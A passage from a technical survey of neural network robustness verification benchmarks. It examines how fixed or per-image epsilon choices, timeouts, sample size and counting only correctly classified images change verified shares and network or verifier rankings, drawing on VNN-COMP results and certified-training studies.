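| 0.02 | 0 | 50% | 16% |
| 0.04 | −1.39 | 8% | 6% |

The same network looks very robust, middling or fragile depending on which of three reasonable-looking values of ε the author chooses. Even a small increase in ε, from 0.02 to 0.022, lowers the robust share from 50% to 42%.

A σ of 0.5 is realistic. The critical epsilons of the network relu_9_200 have a mean of 0.072 and a standard deviation of 0.038. If they follow a log-normal distribution, σ is 0.50 and the median is 0.064. The same calculation gives a σ between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other four networks with published standard deviations.

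### Networks that swap places

If two networks have the same σ, the one with the higher median is more robust at every ε. If their σ differs, their curves cross exactly once, at

ln ε = (σ_B ln m_A − σ_A ln m_B) / (σ_B − σ_A)

If a network B has a median of 0.025, slightly higher than that of network A in the example above, but twice the spread (σ = 1), the formula gives a crossing at ε = 0.016.

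| ε | Network A robust | Network B robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% | 82% |
| 0.016 | 67% | 67% |
| 0.02 | 50% | 59% |
| 0.04 | 8% | 32% |

Network B has more images with large critical radii than network A, but also more with radii near zero. A would rank first in a benchmark at ε = 0.01, and B would rank first at 0.02. For some pairs of networks, the ranking changes at an ε where both networks' shares of robust images are close to 0% or 100%, so the choice of ε makes no practical difference to the ranking.

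Bosman and colleagues found such a reversal between two of their real networks, net and relu_4_1024. At ε = 0.012, a value that many studies use, net was robust on 100% of its correctly classified training images and relu_4_1024 on 93%. At ε = 0.04, the figures were 49% for net and 66% for relu_4_1024. Both gaps are roughly two and a half times their standard error, so chance in the choice of images probably doesn't explain them, although this is a striking pair picked from 66 possible ones. The ranking of relu_4_1024 and net_256x6 also reverses, at an ε between 0.06 and 0.08, but relu_4_1024 stays ahead of the weakest network, nn, at every ε.

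Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, can produce larger reversals. The team retrained relu_4_1024 in two ways, once with a fast one-step attack (FGSM) at ε = 0.2 and once with PGD at ε = 0.3. They then attacked both versions with PGD and measured the accuracy that remained:

| ε of the attack | FGSM-trained | PGD-trained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 97.8% | 78.2% |
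| 0.2 | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| 0.3 | 15.4% | 63.2% |

At ε = 0.3 the PGD-trained version is ahead by 48 percentage points, but a study that reported only ε = 0.2 would make the two methods look about equally good.

The gap between two networks depends on ε even where their order stays the same. In *Veriphi*, Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) compared ordinary and PGD training on CIFAR-10, with 512 test images at each ε. At ε = 0.001, they verified 82% of the images for the ordinary network and 94% for the PGD-trained one. At ε = 0.006, they verified 1% and 67%. These numbers need some caution because, in the study's MNIST results, the verified share for one network rises from 18% at ε = 0.01 to 78% at ε = 0.08. For a fixed network and fixed images, the robust share cannot rise as ε grows, and drawing new random images for each ε would account for a few points of the increase at most.

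### The same images on different networks

If images that are fragile for one network in a benchmark were also fragile for the others, an author could set ε once for each image and use it for every network. Bosman and colleagues computed Spearman's rank correlation between the critical epsilons of the same images on every pair of networks. The correlation is 1 if the images have the same order on both networks and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

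On training images, the correlation between networks averaged 0.55. It was highest (0.82) for two six-layer networks that differ only in width, and lowest (0.18) for net and relu_4_1024, the pair that swaps places. On test images the average was only 0.39, and some pairs that agreed well on training images agreed much less. The correlation between relu_9_200 and relu_3_50, for example, fell from 0.74 to 0.27. The counterexamples also varied, as networks misclassified the same digit in different ways. An image's fragility thus depends partly on the image and partly on the network, so a set of images selected as difficult for one network may be of ordinary difficulty for another.

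The distributions as a whole were more stable. The team found no statistically significant difference between training and test images for any of the 12 networks, and they conclude that training images are sufficient to measure a network's robustness. However, the mean critical epsilon was higher on the training images for ten networks and the same for the other two, with an average difference of about 0.004, or 7%. A difference of this size could be due to chance for a single network, but none of the 12 networks had a higher mean on the test images, which could mean that training makes a network slightly more robust on the images it was trained on. But all 12 networks were evaluated on nearly the same images, so the first 100 training images may just be a little easier than the first 100 test images.

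### Timeouts near the critical value

As in the two-neuron network, proofs become harder as ε approaches the image's critical epsilon from below. Just above it, counterexamples occupy only a tiny part of the box, so an attack may miss them.

Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, while testing whether a solver can reuse work from one instance on the next. They used ten MNIST test images and three of the 12 networks, again keeping only correctly classified images. They first swept ε from 0.001 to 0.4 in steps of 0.02. They then approached the point where the result changed from verified to falsified, working from both sides in steps of 0.002 until a query timed out. Each query had a one-hour time limit.

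| Network | Verified | Falsified | Error | Timeout | Timeouts as a share of all queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| net | 104 | 10 | 2 | 144 | 55% |
| net_256x2 | 118 | 26 | 1 | 138 | 49% |
| net_256x4 | 63 | 0 | 0 | 192 | 75% |

Of the 798 queries, 474 timed out, many of them in the region where the answer changes. Some of these timeouts were due to the difficulty of that region, and others to the solver. SYMPHONY is a general mixed-integer optimisation program with no built-in attack, and it timed out on most of the instances that should have been falsified. A modern verifier would start with an attack, which would probably have settled many of the queries at large ε within seconds. The results in the table therefore depend more on this solver than on the networks. For net_256x4, the table contains no counterexamples, although the sweep included ε values far above that network's average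 critical epsilon of about 0.07.

When SYMPHONY reused the search tree from a nearby ε where it had already completed a proof, it solved 170 instances that had timed out when it started from scratch.

For larger or adversarially trained networks, even a state-of-the-art verifier leaves wide intervals. The next table gives the 2025 study's results on test images. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic signs. The "no answer" column gives the share of images for which every query failed. Bosman and colleagues used α,β-CROWN for every network in the table except relu_4_1024.

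| Network | Training | Timeout or error near the critical value | No answer at any ε | Average width of interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| relu_4_1024 (MNIST) | ordinary | 19% | 0% | 0.003 |
| relu_4_1024 (MNIST) | PGD | 31% | 0% | 0.003 |
| convMedG (MNIST) | ordinary | 78% | 0% | 0.016 |
| convMedG (MNIST) | PGD, ε = 0.3 | 100% | 0% | 0.036 |
| 7_1024 (GTSRB) | ordinary | 63% | 0% | 0.010 |
| 7_1024 (GTSRB) | PGD | 85% | 0% | 0.029 |
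| conv_big (CIFAR-10) | ordinary | 39% | 22% | 0.007 |
| conv_big (CIFAR-10) | PGD | 51% | 47% | 0.046 |

For the PGD-trained traffic sign network, the lower ends of the intervals average 0.015 and the upper ends about 0.044. At ε = 0.03, many of its images would be neither verified nor falsified. The team considered the CIFAR-10 results too incomplete to analyse further. They found that the critical radii of most of the adversarially trained networks did not fit a log-normal distribution, so the formula above is safest for small networks with ordinary training.

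Timeouts can also make the verified share fall faster than the robust share as ε grows. With σ = 0.5, raising ε by a third lowers the robust share by at most 23 percentage points. When ε rose by a third in Le and Cao's seed study, the mean verified share on MNIST fell by 59 points. Their networks may have had unusually similar critical epsilons across images, or the five-minute limit may have left many robust images unproved.

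### How many images are enough

A verified share from a limited number of images also has a sampling error. If the true share is p and the n images are a random sample, the 95% margin of error is approximately

± 1.96 √( p(1 − p) / n )

The error is largest when p is 50%, which is also where a change in ε has the greatest effect.

| Images | Margin of error at 50% | Margin of error at 92% |
|---|---|---|
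| 30 | ±18 points | ±10 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±5 points |
| 400 | ±5 points | ±3 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | ±2 points |

With 15 images per network, as in mnistfc, the margin of error at 50% is about 25 percentage points, so such a benchmark gives only a rough idea of how robust each network is. The formula accounts only for the choice of images, and differences between training seeds add further uncertainty.

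It also assumes that the images are a random sample. The first 100 images in a file are usually fine if the file is in random order, but so small a set can have an uneven mix of classes. Bosman, Münz and colleagues compared the critical epsilons of different digits on MNIST classifiers and found significant differences between classes in most cases. A benchmark with many images of a fragile digit will make a network look less robust. Drawing the same number of images from each class avoids this.

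In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues studied how many images are needed to compare two networks. They computed critical epsilons for 1,000 MNIST images, 100 per digit, on three of the 12 networks, and repeatedly drew smaller samples from the results. Their measure, the robustness margin, is the largest ε at which a chosen share of correctly classified images, for instance 95%, is robust. The usual procedure fixes ε and reports the share of robust images. For the illustrative network with median 0.02 and σ = 0.5, the 95% margin is 0.02 × e^(−1.645 × 0.5), or about 0.009.

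Reliably identifying the more robust of two networks took about 100 images if the calculation assumed a log-normal distribution, and at least 200 if it did not. With smaller samples, the method usually gave overlapping confidence intervals rather than a wrong ranking. Kielhöfer and colleagues therefore suggest adding images one at a time until the intervals separate.

The robustness margin still depends on a choice, because someone has to pick the 95%. At that threshold, net is level with relu_4_1024 and more robust than net_256x4, although its mean critical epsilon on training images in the 2025 study was much lower than that of net_256x4 (0.042 against 0.072). With a high required share, the margin describes the most fragile images, much as a benchmark with a small ε does. Requiring only half of the images to be robust would favour net_256x4 and relu_4_1024.

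### What a full distribution costs

The searches on the 12 networks took 8,132 hours of processor time, or about 3.5 hours for each pair of network and image. At that rate, two searches would exceed VNN-COMP's six-hour cap on a whole benchmark, although verifiers that run on graphics processors can be much faster. A search needs about 12 queries, compared with one for a fixed ε, and many of the 12 fall close to the critical value, where queries take longest. Adversarial training makes the searches even slower. For the small network nn, FGSM training raised the total from 171 hours to 972 and the number of timeouts from 3 to 209.

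A single ε is enough when the application determines it. If a camera's noise never changes a pixel by more than 2/255, the network's behaviour at 8/255 is irrelevant, and so is any crossing above 2/255. A single ε is also enough to check whether a new version of a network still meets a fixed requirement. For a general claim that one network is more robust than another, testing two or three well-separated values would reveal many of the reversals described above with a fraction of the computation of a full search. Some of these queries can be skipped, since a proof of robustness at the largest ε also covers the smaller ones, and a counterexample at the smallest ε also disproves robustness at the larger ones.

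The instances that best distinguish good verifiers from one another are often those with an ε near the image's critical epsilon. In the illustrative network, only 16% of images have a critical epsilon within 10% of a fixed ε of 0.02, and only 6% do when ε is 0.01 or 0.04. Most of the remaining instances are easier, so a large benchmark may contain few that distinguish the best tools. Some authors therefore search for a separate ε for each image.

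## A separate epsilon for each image: the OVAL instances

The Marabou team's 2021 CIFAR-10 benchmark fixed ε at 0.012 and 0.024 and hardly separated the best tools. Four of them solved 52 or 53 instances each, and all but one of their answers were counterexamples. OVAL, a research group at the University of Oxford, instead chose a separate ε for each image, large enough to prevent a quick proof and small enough to leave no obvious counterexample.

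### Tuning epsilon with a reference verifier

Lu and Kumar (2019) used an early version of the method in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*. They trained a graph neural network to choose which neuron branch and bound should split next. To test it, they needed instances that take many splits but can still be solved in reasonable time.

For each instance, Lu and Kumar took a CIFAR-10 image that the network classified correctly, picked one wrong class at random, and looked for an ε at which it was hard to prove that this class never scores higher than the correct one. Their reference verifier was BaBSR. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) introduced its strategy for splitting ReLUs, which estimates how much each possible split would improve the bound and chooses the one with the largest estimate. They ran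 BaBSR in a binary search over ε and kept only values at which it either proved the property or ran out of time. At a typical chosen ε, about 1,300 of the smallest network's 3,172 ReLUs were unstable.

The random target class affects the result of the search. Each wrong class k has its own critical epsilon ε*ₖ, and the critical epsilon of the image is the smallest of them:

ε* = minimum over k ≠ y of ε*ₖ

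Suppose a change of 3/255 can make the network classify an image of a cat as a dog, but it takes 9/255 to make it answer "truck". If the random target is "truck", the search may settle on an epsilon of 8/255, even though a change that size can already make the network classify the cat as a dog.

The three networks differ in width and depth. Lu and Kumar trained all of them with a method that uses guaranteed bounds to make a network robust.

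| Network | Layers | ReLUs | Test instances | BaBSR's time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 3,172 | 1,666 | 1 hour |
| Wide | as Base, with twice as many channels | 6,244 | 300 | 2 hours |
| Deep | 4 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 6,756 | 250 | 2 hours |

The Base instances fall into three difficulty classes according to how long BaBSR took on each. The table also gives the results of MIPplanet, a verifier that passes the whole problem to a commercial mixed-integer solver.

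| Class | BaBSR's time | Instances | BaBSR, average | MIPplanet, average | MIPplanet timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | under 800 s | 467 | 545 s | 1,499 s | 16.5% |
| Medium | 800 to 2,400 s | 773 | 1,370 s | 2,241 s | 43.0% |
| Hard | over 2,400 s | 426 | 3,128 s | 2,251 s | 46.2% |

From medium to hard, BaBSR's average time more than doubles, while MIPplanet's rises by ten seconds. MIPplanet is slower than BaBSR on the first two classes and faster on the hard one. The class labels are therefore a much better guide to difficulty for BaBSR than for a different kind of verifier.

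Lu and Kumar warn that BaBSR's timeout rates on the easy and medium classes are not comparable with those of other methods. BaBSR has no timeouts there because an instance on which it timed out could not have entered either class. The hard class has the opposite bias. It consists of instances on which BaBSR is slow, so almost any other method has a good chance of looking better on them. But this bias does not fully explain the success of the learned splitting rule. On the easy class, where only BaBSR was guaranteed to finish within 800 seconds, the learned rule still halved the average time, to 273 seconds.

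### Between a failed proof and a failed attack

For the 2021 competition, the OVAL team built a smaller set, oval21, without using a complete verifier in the search. It has three networks, robustly trained for ε = 2/255, with the same layer structure and numbers of ReLUs as Lu and Kumar's. For each network, the team drew ten correctly classified images at random from the CIFAR-10 test set. The property is untargeted, unlike the one Lu and Kumar used.

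As *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* describes, two binary searches between 0 and 16/255 determine each ε. One finds the largest ε at which a standard attack fails to find a counterexample. The other finds the smallest ε at which a bound based on the triangle approximation of each ReLU fails to prove robustness. With ε_lb for the smaller of the two results and ε_ub for the larger, the benchmark uses

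ε = ⅓ ε_lb + ⅔ ε_ub

Normally the bound fails first. If it fails from 3/255 and the attack fails up to 6/255, the instance gets an ε of 5/255, where neither method gives an answer. The true answer is unknown at that point, because the critical epsilon could lie on either side of 5/255. (The search tolerance, given as 0.1, cannot refer to the 0-to-1 brightness scale, on which the whole search range is only 0.063 wide. It is presumably a tenth of one brightness step.)

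Each instance has a limit of 720 seconds, so the 30 instances fill the six-hour cap exactly. In 2021 the best two tools, α,β-CROWN and the OVAL team's own verifier, each found 12 proofs and two counterexamples and each left 16 instances undecided. The OVAL verifier came first on the benchmark because it was faster. Other tools solved 13, eight, six and three instances. Another tool, nnv, reported 16 proofs but received a negative score because some of its answers conflicted with those of other tools. The competition used the set again the following year, and *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes the same generation procedure.

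### 690 instances from a test of tree size

Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) used a looser criterion in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*. They tested Oliva, a verifier that prioritizes the cases most likely to contain a counterexample. Their reference verifier, BaB-baseline, checks cases in the order it creates them. Oliva can improve on that order only if there are several cases to choose from.

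The search starts at 8/255, the middle of the range from 0 to 16/255. If BaB-baseline settles the instance without splitting, its branch-and-bound tree has a single node, and the search tries a larger ε after a proof or a smaller one after a counterexample. As soon as the tree has more than one node, the search accepts that ε and goes to the next image, though more than half of the accepted instances produced trees of 50 to 1,000 nodes.

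The resulting set has 690 instances on two fully connected MNIST networks and the three oval21 networks. The table shows how many each tool solved within 1,000 seconds. Oliva has two variants, and the table reports the greedy one, which always follows the most suspicious case.

| Network | Images | Instances | BaB-baseline | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Oliva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 70 | 100 | 96 | 87 | 99 | 95 |
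| MNIST, 4 layers | 52 | 78 | 65 | 44 | 54 | 67 |
| Base | 53 | 173 | 42 | 58 | 70 | 154 |
| Wide | 53 | 196 | 40 | 63 | 65 | 131 |
| Deep | 40 | 143 | 33 | 55 | 55 | 92 |
| Total | | 690 | 276 | 307 | 343 | 539 |

BaB-baseline left 414 instances (60%) undecided. Of these, 397 are on the three CIFAR-10 networks, where it solved fewer than one instance in four. It solved 96% of the instances on the smaller MNIST network, so the same criterion produced a much easier set there than on the CIFAR-10 networks.

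The instances are also not fully independent. They come from 268 image-network pairs, an average of about 2.6 instances per pair, although the procedure as described keeps only one ε per image. A tool that does well on one image may therefore solve three or four instances.

The test of tree size also doesn't exclude instances that a good attack would refute, whereas oval21's attack search does. Most of the 690 instances are probably not that easy, because NeuralSAT ran an attack first and still left 347 undecided. But the share of instances with counterexamples affects the comparison. Zhang and colleagues found that Oliva was much faster than BaB-baseline on instances with counterexamples and about equally fast on provable ones, so it would have shown little benefit on a set of only robust instances.

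### Why the verified share says nothing about robustness

When ε is fixed, a good enough verifier proves more instances for a more robust network. Tuning ε for each image removes this connection, because a more robust network gets a larger ε. The effect is exact for the two-neuron network and its variant with halved output weights, which tolerates twice as large a change. The table applies the oval21 formula to both, with interval bounds as the quick proof method.

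| Margin | Interval bound fails from | Critical epsilon | Chosen ε | True minimum margin | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 | −0.67 |
| 1 − ½ReLU(x) − ½ReLU(−x) | 1 | 2 | 1.67 | 0.17 | −0.67 |

The two instances have the same answer, the same true minimum and the same loose bound. They would be equally difficult for a verifier, and its results would not show that one network is twice as robust as the other. For the same reason, BaB-baseline solved a smaller share of instances on Wide (20%) than on Base (24%), but this is not evidence that Wide is less robust.

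The ε values themselves contain the information about robustness. For each image, the two oval21 searches give a range that should contain the critical epsilon, to within the search tolerance. If an author publishes both ends of that range with the instances, readers can compare the networks' robustness without running a verifier.

### The case for and against tuning

The main argument for tuning ε for each image is efficiency, because a fixed ε is close to the critical value for only a minority of images. In a benchmark with room for just 30 instances, using 25 of them for problems that every tool solves in a second would be wasteful. Tuning also suits research on branching, since a splitting rule has no effect on an instance that needs no splits.

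However, the selection favours or penalises particular tools. Zhang and colleagues kept an instance only if BaB-baseline could not solve it immediately, but they set no such condition for the other tools. Which instances were hard also varied widely between tools. α,β-CROWN solved 111 that BaB-baseline did not, and BaB-baseline solved 80 that α,β-CROWN did not. For their MNIST experiments, Lu and Kumar again used BaBSR to select the instances, yet MIPplanet solved those for the smallest network in less than half BaBSR's average time. But it timed out on 99% and 83% of those for the two larger networks.

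Speed-ups measured on a tuned set may also be much larger than a user would see. For someone checking a thousand images at one required ε, a single bound or a quick attack will settle many instances, and a better search order doesn't speed those up. A claim such as Oliva's "up to 80×" on CIFAR-10 applies to the instances that need a search.

The amount of computation needed for tuning depends on the reference. BaBSR needs about 735 hours of processor time to run the 1,666 Base instances once (Lu and Kumar's average times multiplied by the number of instances), and the search also had to try values of ε that it rejected. The oval21 searches need only attacks and single bounds, which take far less computation, and they do not tie the instances to one complete verifier's branching strategy.

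### Five verifiers on oval21 in 2026

In 2026, Troxell and colleagues ran five current verifiers on the 30 oval21 instances. They used a server with 32 processor cores and no graphics processor, and allowed 360 seconds per instance, half the competition's limit. A timeout counts as 360 seconds in the average times.

| Verifier | Solved in 2026, of 30 | Average time in 2026 | Solved in 2021, of 30 |
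|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | 20 | 110.6 s | 6 |
| NeuralSAT | 18 | 160.9 s | not entered |
| α,β-CROWN | 15 | 237.1 s | 14 |
| PyRAT | 8 | 283.9 s | not entered |
| nnenum | 3 | 328.9 s | 3 |

The five tools' results on oval21 still vary widely, from 10% to 67% of instances solved. On mnistfc, which uses two fixed values of ε, the same tools solved between 39% and 52% in the same test. PyRAT came first on mnistfc and fourth on oval21. The two benchmarks also use different networks, so the choice of ε may not be the only reason for the wider spread on oval21.

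The order at the top is uncertain. Even if Marabou solved every instance that α,β-CROWN did and five more, a sign test would give p = 0.06. The hardware also affects the comparison, because α,β-CROWN is designed for graphics processors and had none here. The gap between Marabou and PyRAT is statistically significant however their solved instances overlap. Marabou's average time is below 120 seconds, which would be impossible if its ten unsolved instances had all run for the full 360 seconds, so some of them must have ended early or been left out of the average.

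Some oval21 instances are hard for most tools, regardless of how they were selected. At most two of the five verifiers proved any of instances 10 to 16. For each instance, Troxell and colleagues estimated how many input values the margin is effectively sensitive to. The estimate is 1 if a single value matters and r if r values matter equally. For these seven instances it exceeds 1,000 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, more than twice the highest estimate for any mnistfc instance. Because the sensitivity is spread so widely, a verifier cannot make the problem much easier by splitting the ranges of a few pixels.

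## Correctly classified images and timeouts: six certified networks from 2026

Even when every image gets the same ε, the verified share depends on whether the author divides by all test images or only the correctly classified ones, and on how the author counts images on which the verifier timed out. The Challenging Certified Training benchmark from the 2026 competition comes with enough figures to calculate both effects.

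Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University built the benchmark from six image classifiers. He used a form of certified training called MTL-IBP, which minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

w × (loss under interval bounds) + (1 − w) × (loss on an attacked image)

A larger w generally gives more proofs but lower accuracy on unperturbed images. All six networks use CNN-7, a common convolutional architecture, and three use a wider version of it. Four networks classify images from CIFAR-10, and two classify images from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

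Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows the results that Ladner and colleagues report, plus a column for certified accuracy divided by standard accuracy.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Verified share of correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 79.1% |
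| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 59.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 67.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 67.7% |

### All test images, or only the correct ones

Certified accuracy counts the images that are both correctly classified and verified, and divides by the whole test set. Many verification benchmarks drop misclassified images first, so their percentages correspond to the last column. The two measures are related by

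certified accuracy = standard accuracy × verified share of correctly classified images

Counting only correctly classified images can reverse the ranking of two networks. The CIFAR-10 CNN-7 at 8/255 is almost 8 percentage points ahead of the TinyImageNet CNN-7 in certified accuracy, but more than 5 points behind in the share of correctly classified images that are certified. The TinyImageNet network classifies fewer images correctly, but α,β-CROWN can prove a larger share of them robust at the much smaller ε used for that network.

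Those two networks do different tasks, so nobody would have to choose between them, but an older example shows the same reversal between networks for a single task. In *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, Müller, Serre and colleagues (2021) presented GPUPoly, a verifier that runs a form of linear bound propagation on a graphics processor. They removed the misclassified images and called the rest "candidates". The next table covers four of their residual networks for CIFAR-10, all tested on the same first 1,000 images at ε = 8/255. The last column gives the proofs from CR-IBP, a looser method that mixes interval and CROWN bounds.

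| Network | Candidates | Verified by GPUPoly | Share of all 1,000 | Share of candidates | Verified by CR-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 372 | 268 | 26.8% | 72.0% | 138 |
| SkipNet18 | 321 | 260 | 26.0% | 81.0% | 114 |
| ResNetTiny | 371 | 244 | 24.4% | 65.8% | 203 |
| ResNet34 | 356 | 229 | 22.9% | 64.3% | 126 |

Over all 1,000 images, ResNet18 has eight more proofs than SkipNet18, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among candidates, SkipNet18's proof rate is 9 percentage points higher, nearly three standard errors, because it has 51 fewer candidates.

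The share of candidates proved robust can therefore rise when a network becomes less accurate. Suppose that a network classifies 80 of 100 images correctly and a verifier proves 60 of them robust, a share of 75%. If retraining makes the network misclassify ten of the 20 unproved images and the number of proofs stays at 60, the share rises to 86%, while certified accuracy remains 60%.

Something similar happens with real networks. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned several certified training methods in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* and compared the results with earlier ones. One method was CROWN-IBP, from 2020. Its earlier figures at ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10 came from *CTBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests training methods under equal conditions. The earlier network had a standard accuracy of 67.60% and a certified accuracy of 57.11%, while one of the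 retuned networks reached 76.33% and 60.94%. The retuned network is better on both measures, but a smaller share of its correctly classified images is verified (79.8%, compared with 84.5%).

Certified accuracy is therefore the safer measure for comparing networks on the same task, but it cannot exceed standard accuracy. A certified accuracy of 28% on TinyImageNet mostly reflects how hard it is to sort photographs into 200 classes. The share of correctly classified images that are certified is the right figure for someone who already has a network and wants to know how many of its correct answers hold under perturbation. Readers can calculate both figures if a paper gives the number of test images, correct classifications and proofs, as Müller and colleagues did.

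The timeout rate also depends on which images are counted. α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks, or 5.0%. In about 23,300 of those tasks, the network misclassifies the image, so no search is needed. Among the remaining 36,700, the timeout rate is 8.2% overall and 16.8% for the wide network at 2/255.

### Timeouts as a range

Certified accuracy treats a timeout as a failure, which makes sense if the user needs a proof. As an estimate of how robust the network really is, it is only a lower limit. If every image that timed out were robust, the true figure would be the certified accuracy plus the timeouts:

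certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ certified accuracy + timeouts

| Dataset and ε | CNN-7 | Wide CNN-7 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.04% to 72.62% | 60.28% to 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.49% to 36.83% | 34.60% to 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 27.81% to 30.17% | 28.35% to 32.36% |

The ranges overlap in all three rows, so the results do not settle which network of any pair is more robust on these images. (Each entry is also a single trained network, and another training seed might have given different figures.) In the first row, the normal network has 5.76 points more certified accuracy, but the wide one has 7.75 points more timeouts. If the same share s of the timeouts is robust for both networks, they draw level when

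66.04 + 6.58s = 60.28 + 14.33s, which gives s = 0.74

The wide network is more robust than the normal one above 74% and less robust below it. In the other two rows, the order by certified accuracy would not change if the same share of both networks' timeouts were robust. At 8/255, the wide network could overtake the normal one only if most of its timeouts were robust and most of the normal network's were not.

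The competition later provided some evidence about the timeouts, because Kaulen put 18 of them into the benchmark. Tools found counterexamples for three, if the order of the instances is what it seems to be (discussed below), and proved none of the 18 robust. So at most 15 of the 18, or 83%, are robust. With so few instances, the share of all timeouts that are robust could still be well above or below 74%. α,β-CROWN refuted two of the instances in 12 and 29 seconds after failing for 1,000 seconds in the earlier run, and another tool refuted the third in about four seconds. The competition settings presumably included a better attack, so whether an instance times out depends on the settings as well as on the network and the image.

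Ranges of this size matter because gains in certified training are often no larger. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents a method in which the network learns partly from the outputs of an adversarially trained teacher. This method raises certified accuracy by up to 5.40 percentage points over a variant that copies the teacher's internal features. A verifier can then prove robustness for more images, but whether the network is also more robust depends on the timeouts, which leave 14.33 percentage points undecided for the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255.

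Verifiers without branch and bound seldom time out, but they also leave some instances undecided. GPUPoly runs no attack, so an instance it fails to prove may still be robust. For ResNet18, the true robust share of the 1,000 images could be anywhere from the 26.8% that GPUPoly proves to the standard accuracy of 37.2%. The looser CR-IBP proves only 13.8%. It also ranks ResNetTiny first of the four networks by a wide margin, while GPUPoly ranks it third. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier and time limit as well as the network.

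### Comparing training methods along a trade-off

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the wide network classifies more images correctly and the normal one has more proofs, so which is better depends on how much a user values each measure. Kaulen and colleagues argue that the same problem affects most comparisons of training methods. Researchers usually publish one network per method, and each network has a different balance between correct classifications and proofs. Kaulen and colleagues propose comparing whole Pareto fronts. A network belongs to the front if no other network is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

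To find the fronts, they searched over all the important settings of each training method, including the learning rate, the length of the training phases and the weight given to the bounds. Each search trained 300 networks, in three runs of 100. Completely verifying every network would have taken far too long, so during the search they estimated certified accuracy with quick bounds, trying the fastest first. They then ran α,β-CROWN, with its limit of 1,000 seconds, only on the networks on the resulting front, or on one representative of each group of similar ones.

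The fronts changed several conclusions about the field. For small ε, MTL-IBP gave the highest certified accuracy, but SABR, another recent method, was better for users who want high standard accuracy. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, all four main methods, including plain interval bound training from 2018, contributed networks to the combined front. *CTBench* had already found that the advantage of newer methods shrinks considerably when the older ones get the same training schedule, verifier and care in tuning.

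Choosing settings on the test images also inflated the results. Researchers in this area commonly do this, and Kaulen and colleagues did so in their main experiment for comparability. When they repeated the search for CIFAR-10 on a separate validation set, the fronts were worse throughout at 2/255 and almost throughout at 8/255. Certified accuracies obtained with settings chosen on the test set therefore somewhat overestimate certified accuracy on new images, even though each individual proof is valid.

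Lowering the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds did not change the final fronts, and it reduced verification time for the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208. TinyImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds. The saving is plausible because every timeout uses the whole limit. The 2,994 timeouts on the six benchmark networks alone account for 832 hours.

These comparisons used only one architecture. In a separate trial with several architectures and a 300-second limit, Kaulen and colleagues warn that the short limit may favour smaller models. The 2/255 results are consistent with this. Even with 1,000 seconds, the wide network had more than twice as many timeouts as the normal one, so a study with a short limit could underrate it most. Studies can check for this by reporting each network's timeouts next to its proofs. If the timeouts differ as much as they do here, the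 comparison needs a longer time limit or a more cautious conclusion.

### Sixty instances out of 60,000

The competition's six-hour cap made it impossible to run all 60,000 tasks. Kaulen therefore divided each network's 10,000 tasks into four classes by how long α,β-CROWN had taken in the first run. From each network he drew two instances that took up to 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds and three timeouts. This gave 60 instances, ten per network, with an average time limit of at most six minutes.

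A random sample of 60 would have contained about three timeouts and 23 misclassified images, and most of the rest would probably have been easy. Sampling by class gives 18 timeouts. This makes the benchmark much better at separating strong verifiers, but percentages on it no longer reflect those on the full set. α,β-CROWN settled 95.0% of the full set and 63.3% of the sample. Most of this drop comes from the sampling, because the verifier had settled 42 of the 60 instances (70%) in the first run. The rest comes from the competition's conditions, under which it failed to settle six slow-class instances it had settled before but settled two that had timed out.

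Ladner and colleagues list the run times for each instance but not its class. Each block of ten appears to be ordered from the fastest class to the timeouts, which fits the recorded times well. Assuming this order, the table shows the results for the five tools that solved the most instances. Vibecheck, from Stony Brook University, was the competition's runner-up. The last column is explained below the table.

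| Tool | Up to 10 s, of 12 | 10 to 1,000 s, of 30 | Timeouts, of 18 | Share of all 60 | Weighted share (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 12 | 24 | 2 | 63% | 94% |
| Vibecheck | 11 | 19 | 3 | 55% | 86% |
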